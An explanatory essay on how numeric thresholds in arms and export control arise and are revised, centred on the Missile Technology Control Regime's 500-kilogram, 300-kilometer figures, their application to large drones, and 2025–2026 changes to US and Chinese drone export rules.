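# Where numeric regulatory thresholds come from and how they get revised

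## What a numeric threshold does and who can change it

A numeric threshold is a fixed value of a measured quantity at which a rule begins to apply. Regulators of dangerous technology use such thresholds widely. Export controls are strictest for missiles that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. Nuclear inspectors plan their work around 8 kilograms of plutonium. Computer exporters used to check each machine's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. More recently, governments have attached duties to AI models based on how much computation was used to train them.

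### The parts of a threshold

A numeric threshold involves five things: the danger the rule addresses, the metric that stands in for that danger, the value set on the metric, the duty that begins at that value, and the procedure for changing the rule. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary 1987 agreement to restrain missile exports, illustrates all five. The danger is the spread of missiles that can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The metric combines payload and range, with values of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometers. If an item reaches both values, the exporting government has a duty to refuse nearly every sale. Every member must agree to any change in the values.

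A dispute over "the threshold" may concern its value, its metric or the duty attached to it. A government that finds a rule too strict can ask for a higher value or a different metric, or it can leave the number alone and soften the duty for certain buyers. Changing the value may take only one line of text, but a new metric requires regulators to agree on how to measure it and companies to measure their products again.

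The metric is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the danger itself. Some proxies follow the danger closely. A plutonium bomb requires plutonium, so the number of kilograms a state has is a fairly direct measure of what it could do. Computer speed is a weaker proxy, because a fast computer may help a weapons designer but can also forecast the weather, and its speed doesn't show which use the buyer intends. The computation used to train an AI model roughly indicates how capable the model will be, but it is a poor guide to what people will do with it.

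The unit for that computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that the computer stores as digits and an exponent. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would reach about 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty days. Engineers give the speed of chips and computers in FLOP per second; a teraflop, in this usage, is a trillion FLOP per second. A limit on speed differs from a limit on the total because a slow machine will reach any total if it runs long enough.

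Trade rules usually impose the duty through a control list of goods and technologies that a firm may export only with a government license. Many entries are dual-use items, civilian goods that also have military uses. A firm can still export a listed item if officials approve its application, but they sometimes apply a presumption of denial, which means they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve.

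The MTCR applies this presumption more strictly to Category I, which covers complete rockets and drones at or above the missile threshold and their major subsystems. For these items, the presumption holds whatever the purpose of the export, and governments rarely grant licenses. For the less sensitive items in Category II, officials decide case by case, and the presumption applies when the exporting government judges that the buyer intends to deliver weapons of mass destruction. The only outright ban is on exporting production facilities for Category I items.

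### Why regulators like numbers, and how numbers go wrong

A customs officer can compare a figure on a data sheet with a figure on a list. A manufacturer can do the same before it signs a contract or settles on a design. Neither needs to know much about missiles or weapons physics, or to have access to intelligence about the buyer.

Numbers also limit discretion. An official who wants to favor an ally or a domestic company has less room to do so when the rule depends on kilograms than when it depends on whether a sale seems dangerous. This matters more when dozens of governments run their own licensing systems under a common agreement, because a shared figure gives each a way to judge whether the others are keeping to it. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* describes what happens without one. In 1992 the MTCR's members extended their concern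 beyond nuclear weapons to chemical and biological ones, which are lighter and could be carried by many more missiles. Denying a specific capability was no longer enough, and governments took on what the association calls "a more difficult and subjective assessment" of the importer's intentions.

Officials keep some discretion even under a fixed threshold. They decide what counts as a strong reason to override a presumption of denial and how to classify an item close to the threshold.

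A threshold can cover harmless things and miss dangerous ones, and the missile figures do both. Category I includes space launch vehicles and sounding rockets, which carry research instruments into the upper atmosphere, because a scientific rocket can have the same payload and range as a weapon. This is a problem for governments with space programs. Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes* reports that when Brazil took the chair of the MTCR in 2023, it promised to seek a balance between controlling sensitive missile technology and the right to develop it for legitimate purposes. A missile with a light chemical warhead, meanwhile, can fall below the 500-kilogram threshold and still be a weapon of mass destruction. The members responded by considering intent as well as the number. Since 2003 the MTCR has required "catch-all" controls, which let a government stop the export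 of an unlisted item if the buyer may want it for delivering such weapons.

Changing a threshold's value cannot reduce both the number of harmless items it covers and the number of dangerous items it misses. Raising the value exempts more items of both kinds, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both errors, regulators need a metric that tracks the danger more closely or an additional test alongside the number.

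Technical change makes the errors of a fixed threshold grow. The threshold covers more ordinary products if they keep improving, and it misses more weapons if their makers learn to achieve the same effect with a lighter warhead or a smaller machine. Both can happen at the same time, and then people can disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. How well a threshold works over time therefore depends a good deal on who can revise it and how easily.

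### The Missile Technology Control Regime

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the MTCR, which now has 35 members. India was the last to join, in 2016, a year after Italy alone had blocked its application. China has applied but is not a member. The MTCR describes itself as an informal political understanding that imposes no legally binding obligations. Each member writes the common guidelines and the control list, called the Annex, into its own law and applies them at its own discretion. The regime has no verification system and no penalties. Members cannot veto each other's exports, but they promise to consult before selling something that another member has refused to sell. Some governments impose their own penalties. United States law, for example, imposes sanctions on companies and governments that export controlled missile items to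 certain countries.

A change to the Annex begins as a proposal from a national government. According to the MTCR, a Technical Experts Meeting discusses the proposal and decides by consensus. The plenary, the policy-level meeting of all partners, must then approve the new text. The experts normally meet once, in the week of the plenary, and hold an extra session if the workload requires it. The MTCR has no secretariat. The French foreign ministry circulates the papers and hosts monthly meetings in Paris.

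The partners are supposed to hold a plenary every year, but they held none in 2010, 2018 or 2020, and the latest one the MTCR lists was in Rio de Janeiro in November 2023. According to Brockmann and Héau, the partners failed there for the second year running to agree on a public statement, and apparently could not agree on who would take the chair next. Technical work has continued at a low level. The experts met in The Hague in 2024, and *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, an overview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, records a single change in the April 2024 edition of the Annex: a technical note on iron alloys.

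Each partner applies the common text for itself, so a government can also bypass this procedure by changing how it applies an agreed number without changing the text. It needs nobody else's consent to do this.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, is a formal organization whose founding statute came into force in 1957. It had 175 member states in October 2022 and has admitted several more since. Its safeguards are the inspections and material accounts it uses to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. These safeguards rest on binding law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA covering all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

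The number that guides this work, the significant quantity (SQ), has a much weaker standing. It is the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the making of one explosive device cannot be ruled out. The IAEA (2022) defines it in its safeguards glossary, which, according to the foreword, "has no legal status" and is no basis for settling disputes over what a safeguards agreement means. In the missile regime, by contrast, members negotiate the number line by line but apply it voluntarily.

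Revising an SQ would therefore not require a treaty amendment. The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of experts appointed by the IAEA's Director General, gives technical advice and meets about twice a year. It can recommend a figure, but its advice is not binding. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, has political authority over safeguards. It meets about five times a year and tries for consensus, but it can decide most questions by simple majority, and no single state has a formal veto. A Director General would be unlikely to change such a central figure against the Board's wishes, so revising an SQ is harder in practice than the formal procedure suggests.

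### COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which worked in Paris from 1950 to 1994 to keep military equipment and dual-use goods from the Eastern bloc. By the end, its 17 members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. COCOM too had no treaty behind it, and each member enforced the common lists through national law. Members proposed changes to the lists and adopted them unanimously, in reviews held every few years at first and on a rolling basis later. A member that wanted to export a sensitive listed item to the Eastern bloc also needed the consent of the others, so each government could veto its allies' sales as well as changes to the lists.

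The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM in 1996, without that veto over sales or a named adversary. Brockmann and Héau describe its aim as preventing "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms and dual-use goods anywhere. It has 42 participating states, including Russia and the United States but not China, and has admitted no one since India in 2017. Its decisions are political commitments, which each state carries out through its own law. Participating states propose changes to the control lists, an Experts Group reviews them, and the plenary adopts them by consensus. The plenary normally meets once a year in Vienna, usually in December, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

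At the Wassenaar Arrangement's plenary of December 3 and 4, 2025, the participating states revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites, among others. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) also reports that they removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems because they concluded that these items no longer had military significance. They scheduled the next plenary for December 2026.

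More contentious proposals have fared worse. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in June 2026 that Russia has been using its seat in the MTCR, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a similar body for nuclear exports, to veto new entries on their lists. Several major proposals have failed in the Wassenaar Arrangement since 2022. The United States has also pulled back, and in March 2025 its Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. Even so, governments that could not agree on several new controls did agree to stop controlling underwater lights. The consensus rule allows changes that no member minds much, but these seldom include changes to strategically important thresholds.

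A growing number of states, and the European Union, have adopted controls that the Wassenaar Arrangement discussed but Russia vetoed, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary of events in 2025. The EU can make such controls legally binding because its dual-use regulation requires exporters to obtain authorization for any item on the EU's own list. The European Commission updated that list in September 2026 to match decisions that three of the international regimes had taken in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The update also added further commitments that EU member states had accepted within the Wassenaar Arrangement.

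## The missile threshold of 300 kilometers and 500 kilograms

The US Department of Defense proposed the MTCR's two figures early in a negotiation that the seven founding governments held in secret from late 1982 to early 1987. Members have since added other tests but have never changed the figures.

### How the Defense Department's figures became the rule

In the late 1970s, American officials began to worry that countries with nuclear ambitions would soon have missiles as well. *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997) names India, Israel, Libya, South Korea and Taiwan as countries whose rocket programs concerned them. All five relied on foreign parts and expertise, mostly from industrialized countries, and much of what they bought also had civilian uses. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reported in 1980 that a buyer could acquire American missile technology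 one component at a time through ordinary commercial licenses. Iraq had tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, according to *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994).

The Reagan administration first responded with a directive on space cooperation that had nearly twenty objectives. A second directive, dated November 30, 1982, had only one objective, to hinder the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It covered ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and their supposedly civilian versions, and required American agencies to work with other supplier governments.

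Richard Speier joined the Defense Department that year to start its nonproliferation policy office. He took part in the talks and later wrote a history of them, *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995). He is the main public source on how the figures arose, though not a neutral one. Vann Van Diepen, a State Department official who led American work on the MTCR for many years, warns in a foreword that the history reflects Speier's "dislike of the State Department."

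Speier summarized the negotiation in a chapter of Ollapally's *Controlling Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001). The State Department, he writes, wanted an agreement and would compromise to get one. Its draft let governments decide exports case by case, weighing several objectives. The Defense Department preferred no agreement to a weak one, and it responded with a short list of items that governments would never export. To define the missiles and rockets on the list, the department chose unmanned systems, whatever their purpose, that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. The other governments accepted the list "within months" as the focus of the talks, and Speier's summary doesn't mention any other proposed thresholds.

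The long arguments were about how strictly to restrict exports. The State Department insisted that other governments would never agree to a total embargo, and the Defense Department insisted that nothing less was worth having. The allies waited for nearly a year in 1984 while the two departments argued. The governments settled the matter only in 1986, when they agreed to ban exports of production facilities and to apply a strong presumption of denial to everything else in Category I.

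Space launchers caused a second dispute. Several allies were uneasy about treating them like ballistic missiles, and the United States took about eighteen months to persuade them. According to Bowen, they resisted because controls on space technology would cover civilian goods as well as munitions, could harm relations with developing countries, and threatened joint space projects with countries outside the group. According to Speier, the allies finally admitted that physics left no alternative, because a launcher can also serve as a missile. The seven governments announced the regime on April 16, 1987.

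### Why 500 kilograms and 300 kilometers

Speier explained the figures in a 2007 article, *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense*. A relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon weighs about 500 kilograms, and 300 kilometers is the strategic distance in the most compact theaters where officials thought a state might use nuclear weapons. Bowen identifies these theaters mainly with the Middle East.

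The payload figure therefore depends on an assumption about the skill of the bomb's designer. A Canadian government release that Ozga cites similarly reasons that new nuclear states would probably begin with crude, rather heavy weapons.

The Canadian release explains the range limit slightly differently from Speier, relating 300 kilometers to the distances in a majority of the likely theaters rather than in the smallest ones. On Speier's account, the limit should catch nearly every missile of strategic use, but on the Canadian account it could miss some that matter in smaller regions. The release also justifies the figure on practical grounds, as a "convenient, workable, and achievable" basis for export controls. The strategic argument would have fit 280 or 320 kilometers about as well, so convenience probably settled the exact value.

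Practicality also helps explain why the threshold applies only to unmanned systems, although manned aircraft can deliver nuclear weapons too. An American official said at the 1987 announcement that missiles offered much greater speed and surprise, and that governments could not feasibly control the aircraft market as effectively, where annual trade ran to tens of billions of dollars.

### Trading range for payload

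A missile flies farther with a lighter payload, so a stated range means little unless the payload is also given. In a simplified calculation, a rocket's speed *v* when its fuel runs out is roughly *u* × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), where *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ is the rocket's mass at launch and *m*₁ is its mass without the fuel. Its greatest range is then about *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. This calculation ignores air resistance, the Earth's curvature and gravity's effect while the engine burns.

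Suppose a rocket weighs 1,200 kilograms empty, carries 2,250 kilograms of fuel and has an exhaust speed of 2.2 kilometers per second. It travels about 280 kilometers with a payload of 800 kilograms, about 350 with 500 kilograms and about 410 with 300 kilograms. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as carrying 800 kilograms for 280 kilometers, or 300 kilograms for 410. Neither description meets both parts of the threshold, but the rocket belongs in Category I because it can carry 500 kilograms for more than 300 kilometers.

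The MTCR's Annex requires governments to "take account of the ability to trade off range and payload," wording that the South African government has reproduced in its official gazette. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) still has a note on this trade-off. An official classifying a missile near the threshold therefore has to work out what it could do with a different payload, and the figures on the data sheet may not be enough.

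The United States and China disagreed over whether China's M-11 missile, which had a range of 280 kilometers, reached the threshold. According to Bowen, American officials argued that with a smaller warhead it could fly more than 300 kilometers and still carry over 500 kilograms, which would put it in Category I. The United States had imposed sanctions on Chinese entities for transferring M-11 technology to Pakistan, and it lifted them in 1992 as part of an effort to obtain China's written promise to observe the MTCR guidelines. That promise was much less useful while China denied that the M-11 reached the threshold.

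### The revision of 1992–93

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for several kinds of missile, as Spector (2018) recounts in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*. These warheads were lighter, so the reason for choosing 500 kilograms did not apply to them.

One possible response was to lower the figures, which a member of the British Parliament asked about in June 1991. According to Hansard (1991), the parliamentary record, the minister Douglas Hogg replied that the figures existed to combat the spread of nuclear delivery systems and that the government would need to look carefully at any proposal to change them.

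The MTCR's members kept the figures but broadened the guidelines. In November 1991 they announced that they agreed it was desirable to cover missiles for all weapons of mass destruction. They agreed on the extension in July 1992, and after further technical talks they adopted the revised guidelines on January 7, 1993, as Hogg reported in Hansard (1993). The process took about fourteen months from the announcement. The MTCR then had 22 members, nearly all of them Western democracies, and Russia had not yet joined. Consensus was probably easier to reach than among the present 35.

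In the revision, members expanded the regime's purpose to include chemical and biological weapons. Under a new intent test, a government applies the presumption of denial to a missile of any size if it judges, on "all available, persuasive information," that the buyer intends to use the missile to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Members also added Item 19 to the less restrictive Category II, so that any missile with a range of at least 300 kilometers requires a license regardless of its payload.

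| What the missile can do | Rule from 1987 | Rule from 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km | Strong presumption of denial | Strong presumption of denial |
| Reach 300 km, but only with less than 500 kg | Not listed as a complete missile | License required; presumption of denial if meant for weapons of mass destruction |
| Not reach 300 km with any useful payload | Not listed as a complete missile | Presumption of denial if meant for weapons of mass destruction |

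Lowering the payload figure would have been a poor substitute for the intent test. Small rockets well below both of the old values can carry chemical and biological warheads, and Ozga noted in 1994 that MTCR members regularly exported small missile systems to non-members. A threshold low enough to cover every system that could carry such warheads would have put much of that trade under a presumption of denial. The intent test avoids this, but it restores some of the discretion that a fixed number limits.

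The United States had already tried something similar in its own law. Exports to Iraq had shown that the Commerce Department could not stop a sale on missile grounds unless the item was on the MTCR list. In December 1990 the administration began to require licenses for any export to foreign missile projects that it considered a proliferation concern. After the Gulf War it encouraged other MTCR members to adopt comparable controls, but they did not agree on a catch-all provision for the regime until 2003.

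### What the threshold achieved

The best-known success attributed to the MTCR is the end of Condor II, a rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 kilometers that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. Argentina described it as a satellite launcher, but in July 1988 American intelligence revealed a plan to provide Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each. Western European firms were supplying the project, including some in MTCR countries, whose governments had enforced the guidelines laxly. At their first policy meeting, in September 1988, members stressed the need to restrain the project, and the United States pressed Italy and West Germany to improve their controls. Argentina canceled Condor II in 1990. Bowen attributes the cancellation largely to the embargo and American diplomatic pressure.

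The case is good evidence that suppliers can stop a program by acting together. It is weaker evidence for setting the limit at 300 kilometers, because a missile with about three times that range would have exceeded almost any limit the members might have chosen.

Spector reports that South Korea agreed with the United States in 2001 to limit its offensive missiles to ranges below 300 kilometers. Diplomats had chosen that number to govern exports, but the agreement used it to restrict what South Korea could build for its own forces. South Korea later gained permission for longer ranges.

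The MTCR's definitions also spread to other rules. The UN Security Council used the Annex to define the missile items in its restrictions on North Korea and Iran, and those restrictions were tougher than the MTCR's own because they did not leave approval to the exporting government. By 2018 Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia had formally promised to follow the guidelines without being members, and Israel had given a similar pledge to the United States. In several cases, the United States supported a country's membership only if it eliminated its Category I missiles, so a threshold for exports was also used to judge which missiles a country should own.

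Spector also lists as successes programs that Brazil, Taiwan and South Africa ended, and missiles that Libya and several Eastern European countries gave up. He concedes that outside events helped in virtually every case. Some countries changed leaders or became more secure, the Soviet Union collapsed, and many governments wanted closer ties with the West. He argues that the MTCR still mattered because it gave diplomats an agreed standard to press for when such opportunities arose.

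Accounts differ on how much credit the MTCR deserves for curbing missile programs. Van Diepen (2022), in *Origins and Development of the Hague Code of Conduct*, says that the loss of Western technology contributed directly to the end of Condor II, Brazil's renunciation of military ballistic missiles in 1995 and the stagnation of Libya's program. He links the removal of missiles from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to the breakup of the Soviet Union, and their elimination in Eastern Europe to the collapse of the Warsaw Pact. Speier credits the MTCR with ending the Eastern European programs as well. Van Diepen's narrower claim is more convincing, because Condor II needed the technology that MTCR members withheld, whereas the Eastern European countries already had their missiles and had new political reasons to give them up.

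Accounts differ on whether China transferred the M-11 missile to Pakistan. Spector counts China's 1992 decision not to transfer it as a success. Van Diepen writes that China exported M-11s, and the ability to produce them, to Pakistan in the early 1990s. Ozga claimed only that the MTCR had delayed the sale, which is easier to reconcile with both accounts.

### Working around the threshold

Van Diepen writes that by the mid-1990s the remaining programs of concern were turning to suppliers outside the MTCR and trying to make missiles and key production inputs themselves. North Korea copied Soviet Scud missiles that it had obtained from Egypt, then sold the means of producing them to Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and Syria. The turn to outside suppliers suggests that the controls had some effect on members' exports, since buyers would otherwise have had less reason to look elsewhere. It also shows that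 the threshold could not prevent sales by governments unwilling to apply it.

In the early 1990s China supplied Iran with solid-fuel and guidance technology for missiles below the MTCR threshold. Iranian engineers built on that technology until they could produce larger solid-fuel missiles. A threshold based on what a finished missile can do may not restrict the knowledge a buyer gains from a smaller one.

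Members have also relaxed export restrictions for buyers they trust. The United States used to apply a general presumption of denial to exports of MTCR-controlled items, even to other members. In September 1993 the Clinton administration began to consider exports for members' peaceful space programs case by case, partly to attract new members and partly to help American firms compete. Brazil and other countries could join without giving up their civilian rockets, provided they abandoned offensive missile programs. The American government now gave more weight to who would own space launchers, although the physics of launchers had not changed since the allies accepted controls on them in the 1980s.

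Missile defense created a similar problem because interceptors are rockets, and the larger ones can exceed the threshold of 300 kilometers and 500 kilograms. Speier wrote in 2007 that Israel's Arrow exceeded it and that the American SM-3, which the United States was working on with Japan, exceeded it slightly. The Bush administration had already declared in December 2002 that it would apply the MTCR so that it did not impede missile defense cooperation with allies. Speier objected that exporting large interceptors would invite other members to make Category I sales of their own. He also warned that buyers could turn interceptors into offensive weapons, as several countries had done with the Soviet SA-2 air defense missile. He preferred that large interceptors be stationed on allied territory under American control, because the MTCR does not treat that as an export.

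## Large drones and the missile threshold

The MTCR's founders included unmanned aircraft in Category I along with rockets, and gave target drones and reconnaissance drones as examples. They did not have in mind large drones that can circle over an area for a day. General Atomics' Reaper, which carries cameras and missiles, and Northrop Grumman's Global Hawk, which does surveillance from high altitude, can each lift more than a ton and fly far beyond 300 kilometers. Neither company built its drone to deliver a nuclear weapon, but both drones belong in Category I because the threshold is based on what an unmanned aircraft could carry, not on its purpose.

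### Why slow aircraft meet the threshold

A limit on a ballistic missile's range is also a limit on its speed. By the simplified formula for a rocket's range, a missile must reach about 6,000 km/h to travel 300 kilometers, and it lands about four minutes after its engine stops. An airplane can cover the same distance slowly because its wings provide lift. The Reaper cruises at less than 400 km/h and needs most of an hour, which gives air defenses time to find it and shoot it down.

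The officials who chose the figures left out speed. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper by Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reprints Speier's account of how, in June 1983, a Defense Department working group described the missiles it wanted to control. The group used payload, range and accuracy, taking the payload from a weapons laboratory's estimate and the range from the Korean theater. Yet an American official in 1987 gave speed as one reason for controlling missiles and not manned aircraft. Officials probably didn't need to include speed in the rule as long as most of the systems that worried them were fast.

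Raising the thresholds would not have separated the Reaper from the Soviet Scud missile, so the MTCR needed another metric. The Scud carries about a ton for about 300 kilometers, and a payload threshold high enough to exempt the Reaper would have exempted the Scud too. According to Karako, the Scud was the only widely proliferated ballistic missile above the threshold in 1987.

Speed is the obvious candidate, but it tracks some dangers better than others. The Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) notes that experts have worried for at least 25 years that buyers could convert drones into cruise missiles, although RAND reports in 2014 and 2018 played down that risk. Some observers also fear that hostile governments or terrorists could use drones to spread chemical or biological agents. A slow aircraft may be a poor way to deliver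 a nuclear bomb through air defenses, but low speed doesn't hinder spraying. The MTCR has covered chemical and biological weapons since 1993.

### How much outside sellers gained

Christopher Ford, then the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, argued in a February 2019 speech, *The Case for Reforming the Missile Technology Control Regime*, that the MTCR had become a competitive advantage for suppliers outside it (Ford, 2019). Members had to overcome a presumption of denial before they could sell a large drone, while outsiders could sell freely and seldom examined their buyers as carefully. He warned that large drones were spreading anyway and that a growing share would come from the least careful sellers.

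Some evidence supports this. A Congressional Research Service briefing cites press and expert reports that name China and the United Arab Emirates as exporters of Category I drones. Neither is a member of the MTCR, though China promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines, and an Emirati official said in 2018 that the Emirates neither produced nor exported such drones. All the American exports of Category I drones listed in the briefing went to fellow members France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) reported that Washington had turned down requests from Saudi Arabia and the Emirates for drones with large payloads.

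Karako argues more broadly that American restrictions spurred the drone and missile industries of Turkey, South Korea and Israel as well as China's, and that they explain why Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones rather than American ones when Russia invaded in February 2022. But Turkey and South Korea are MTCR members, subject to the same guidelines as the United States. The Bayraktar model that Ukraine flew carries only about 150 kilograms, so Category I did not apply to it. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, said in 2020 that the market was moving toward such smaller drones, and that a looser rule for large ones would not win back markets that Chinese and Israeli firms already dominated. American manufacturers probably lost some valuable sales in the Gulf because of the threshold, but it accounts for less of their rivals' growth than Ford and Karako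 suggest.

### The proposal for a speed limit

The United States presented a white paper on drones at the MTCR's 2017 plenary and submitted a formal proposal to the Technical Experts Meeting in March 2018. According to Ford (2020), in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, the proposal would give Category II treatment to drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h, even if they could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. Buyers would have to give assurances that they would not use the drones to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Cruise missiles would remain in Category I whatever their speed, and the rules on production facilities would not change.

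The Annex had no method for measuring a drone's speed. The American proposal defined speed as true airspeed in still air under standard atmospheric conditions. Officials would take the value from the "never-exceed" or maximum operating speed that manufacturers already establish under airworthiness standards, so they would not have to test the aircraft. The proposal also had to define a cruise missile, since a slow one might otherwise have qualified as a drone.

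Over more than two years, the partners discussed the proposal at five Technical Experts Meetings, two intermediate policy meetings and two plenaries. As compromises, the United States lowered the limit to 700 km/h, to leave a wider gap below the speeds of known cruise missiles, and excluded stealth drones from the relaxation. Ford writes that many partners supported the change but others stalled, which prevented a consensus. He gives "a bellicose geopolitical revisionist," presumably Russia, as an example of a country that could block a reform.

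The extension to chemical and biological weapons had passed more quickly, but the MTCR was smaller then and did not include Russia, and that revision made the regime stricter. Other members may have been less willing to agree to the drone proposal because it relaxed the regime for a product in which American companies had a large commercial interest.

### Changing the policy without changing the text

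On July 24, 2020, the Trump administration adopted much of its proposal as national policy without waiting any longer. It would treat selected Category I drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h as Category II. Officials returned to 800 from the compromise figure of 700 because the policy excluded cruise missiles by name, which they thought made the wider gap unnecessary. A Commerce Department rule of January 2021 made the corresponding changes for dual-use exports.

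The United States did not claim to have amended the MTCR. Ford argued that a government can overcome the presumption of denial, just as a court can overcome the presumption of innocence. The United States had already done so in earlier sales to European allies. In his view, the new policy merely stated in advance some of the circumstances in which the United States would consider the presumption overcome. Officials would still review each sale, monitor how buyers used the drones, and forbid buyers to arm an unarmed drone without American consent.

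The weak point in this argument is that the guidelines allow governments to transfer Category I items only on "rare occasions." A policy that sets aside the presumption for a whole class of aircraft, before anyone has applied to buy one, is hard to describe as a rare exception.

Arms control advocates worried mainly about the precedent this set. Kimball reports a fear that other producers of missiles and drones would sidestep the guidelines too. Stohl said that the decision "allows others to ignore international restraints." Van Diepen had warned in February 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could legitimize relaxing them later for conventional ballistic and cruise missiles, because those were also becoming ordinary military equipment.

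The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy. In January 2025, its last month in office, it added National Security Memorandum 28, which gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports to certain partners. Unlike the 2020 policy, the memorandum applied to missiles as well as drones. It kept the strong presumption of denial and still excluded help with production facilities. Karako wrote later that year that it remained unclear whether officials had meaningfully put the changes into practice.

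On September 15, 2025, the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. Officials now judge each sale under the general policy on conventional arms transfers, which takes account of proliferation but has no presumption of denial. One official told Reuters that the aim was to make the United States the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China" (Kuramitsu 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). Reuters also reported that the decision would clear the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers.

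The State Department has grouped drones with the manned aircraft that the founders left out of the MTCR. Speed no longer determines how the department treats a drone, so officials instead have to decide whether an item is a drone or a missile. That decision may be difficult for a small unmanned aircraft that carries explosives and crashes into its target.

### The case for going further

Karako called the 2020 policy "very much a halfway house" at a think-tank event recorded in CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), and he considers the 2025 decision welcome but insufficient. He wants the United States to presume approval rather than denial when close allies seek missiles, drones or help producing them. A bill in Congress would remove the presumption of denial for NATO members, other major allies and the Five Eyes intelligence partners.

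Karako argues that precision guidance has changed what missiles are for. When missiles were inaccurate, they needed nuclear warheads to be of much military use, so a missile program was good evidence of nuclear ambitions. Accurate missiles are useful with conventional warheads, and many armed forces now want large numbers of them. Iran and North Korea, once targets of the controls, have become suppliers to Russia. He adds that allies who cannot obtain conventional missiles may be more tempted by nuclear weapons, and points to South Korea. The United States raised that country's permitted missile range to 800 kilometers in 2012 and removed the limits entirely in 2021.

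This is close to the sequence Van Diepen feared, although so far it is mostly a proposal and not policy. Karako replies to critics that fighter aircraft exports still carry conditions on human rights and the protection of technology. His reply addresses the worry about careless American sales better than the worry about precedent. If each member may presume approval for its own friends, so may Russia, which is also a member. Karako doubts that MTCR norms restrain Russia anyway. If he is right, the United States has less to lose by relaxing its own rules, but the other members still have to decide whether to follow theirs.

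### Whether fixed parameters age badly

Ford concluded from the drone dispute that, in a field that changes quickly, time can damage "even the wisest set of standards" if they depend on fixed technological parameters. As an alternative, he offered the State Department's work on cyberspace. American diplomats were trying to define irresponsible behavior by its effects, not by the tools a state used, so that the norms would survive changes in technology.

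The history of the missile threshold supports only part of this. Technical change produced a new kind of aircraft that met both figures without posing the danger behind them. It did not make 500 kilograms a worse estimate of the weight of a crude nuclear weapon, so the metric became outdated more than the values did. A standard based on effects is also easier to apply to conduct, which others can judge afterwards, than to exports, which an official must approve before the buyer has done anything. Ford's own remedy was another fixed number, a limit of 800 km/h, which governed American policy for about five years before the State Department replaced it with a broader test.

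### New limits for smaller drones in 2026

A government can also keep its numeric thresholds and revise them often. The United States and China both did this in 2026 for smaller, mostly civilian drones, whose export limits depend largely on endurance, or how long a drone can stay in the air.

In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced in the Federal Register (2026) that companies could export drones with an endurance of less than one hour to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement without a license. It also eased exports of longer-range cargo drones and crop sprayers to closer allies, but only for aircraft that could not carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. The Commerce Department thus kept the missile threshold as a cutoff for civilian drones four months after the State Department adopted its fighter-aircraft approach. The bureau expected the changes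 to reduce license applications by only about 30 a year.

A second rule, which took effect on August 13, raised from 30 minutes to three hours the flight endurance at which national security controls begin (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). It also dropped a test of whether a drone could fly in strong wind gusts. Drones released from these controls were still subject to controls on military buyers and uses.

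China followed on October 19 with a revision that loosened its limits on finished drones and tightened those on parts and technology. Guo Xiaobing, who directs arms control research at a Chinese state think tank, compares the old and new limits in Yicai's *优化无人机出口管制及时且必要* (2026). The exact terms are in the Ministry of Commerce's announcement, *商务部 海关总署 中央军委装备发展部公告2026年第49号 公布优化调整无人机相关物项出口管制措施的决定* (2026).

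| Item | Earlier Chinese rule | Rule from November 18, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that can fly for 3 hours or more, beyond the operator's sight | License | License |
| Drone that can fly for 1 to 3 hours, beyond the operator's sight | License | Registration before each shipment if it can fly in gusts of 46.3 km/h; otherwise no control based on endurance |
| Drone with a spraying tank of more than 20 and up to 80 liters | License | No control based on the tank |
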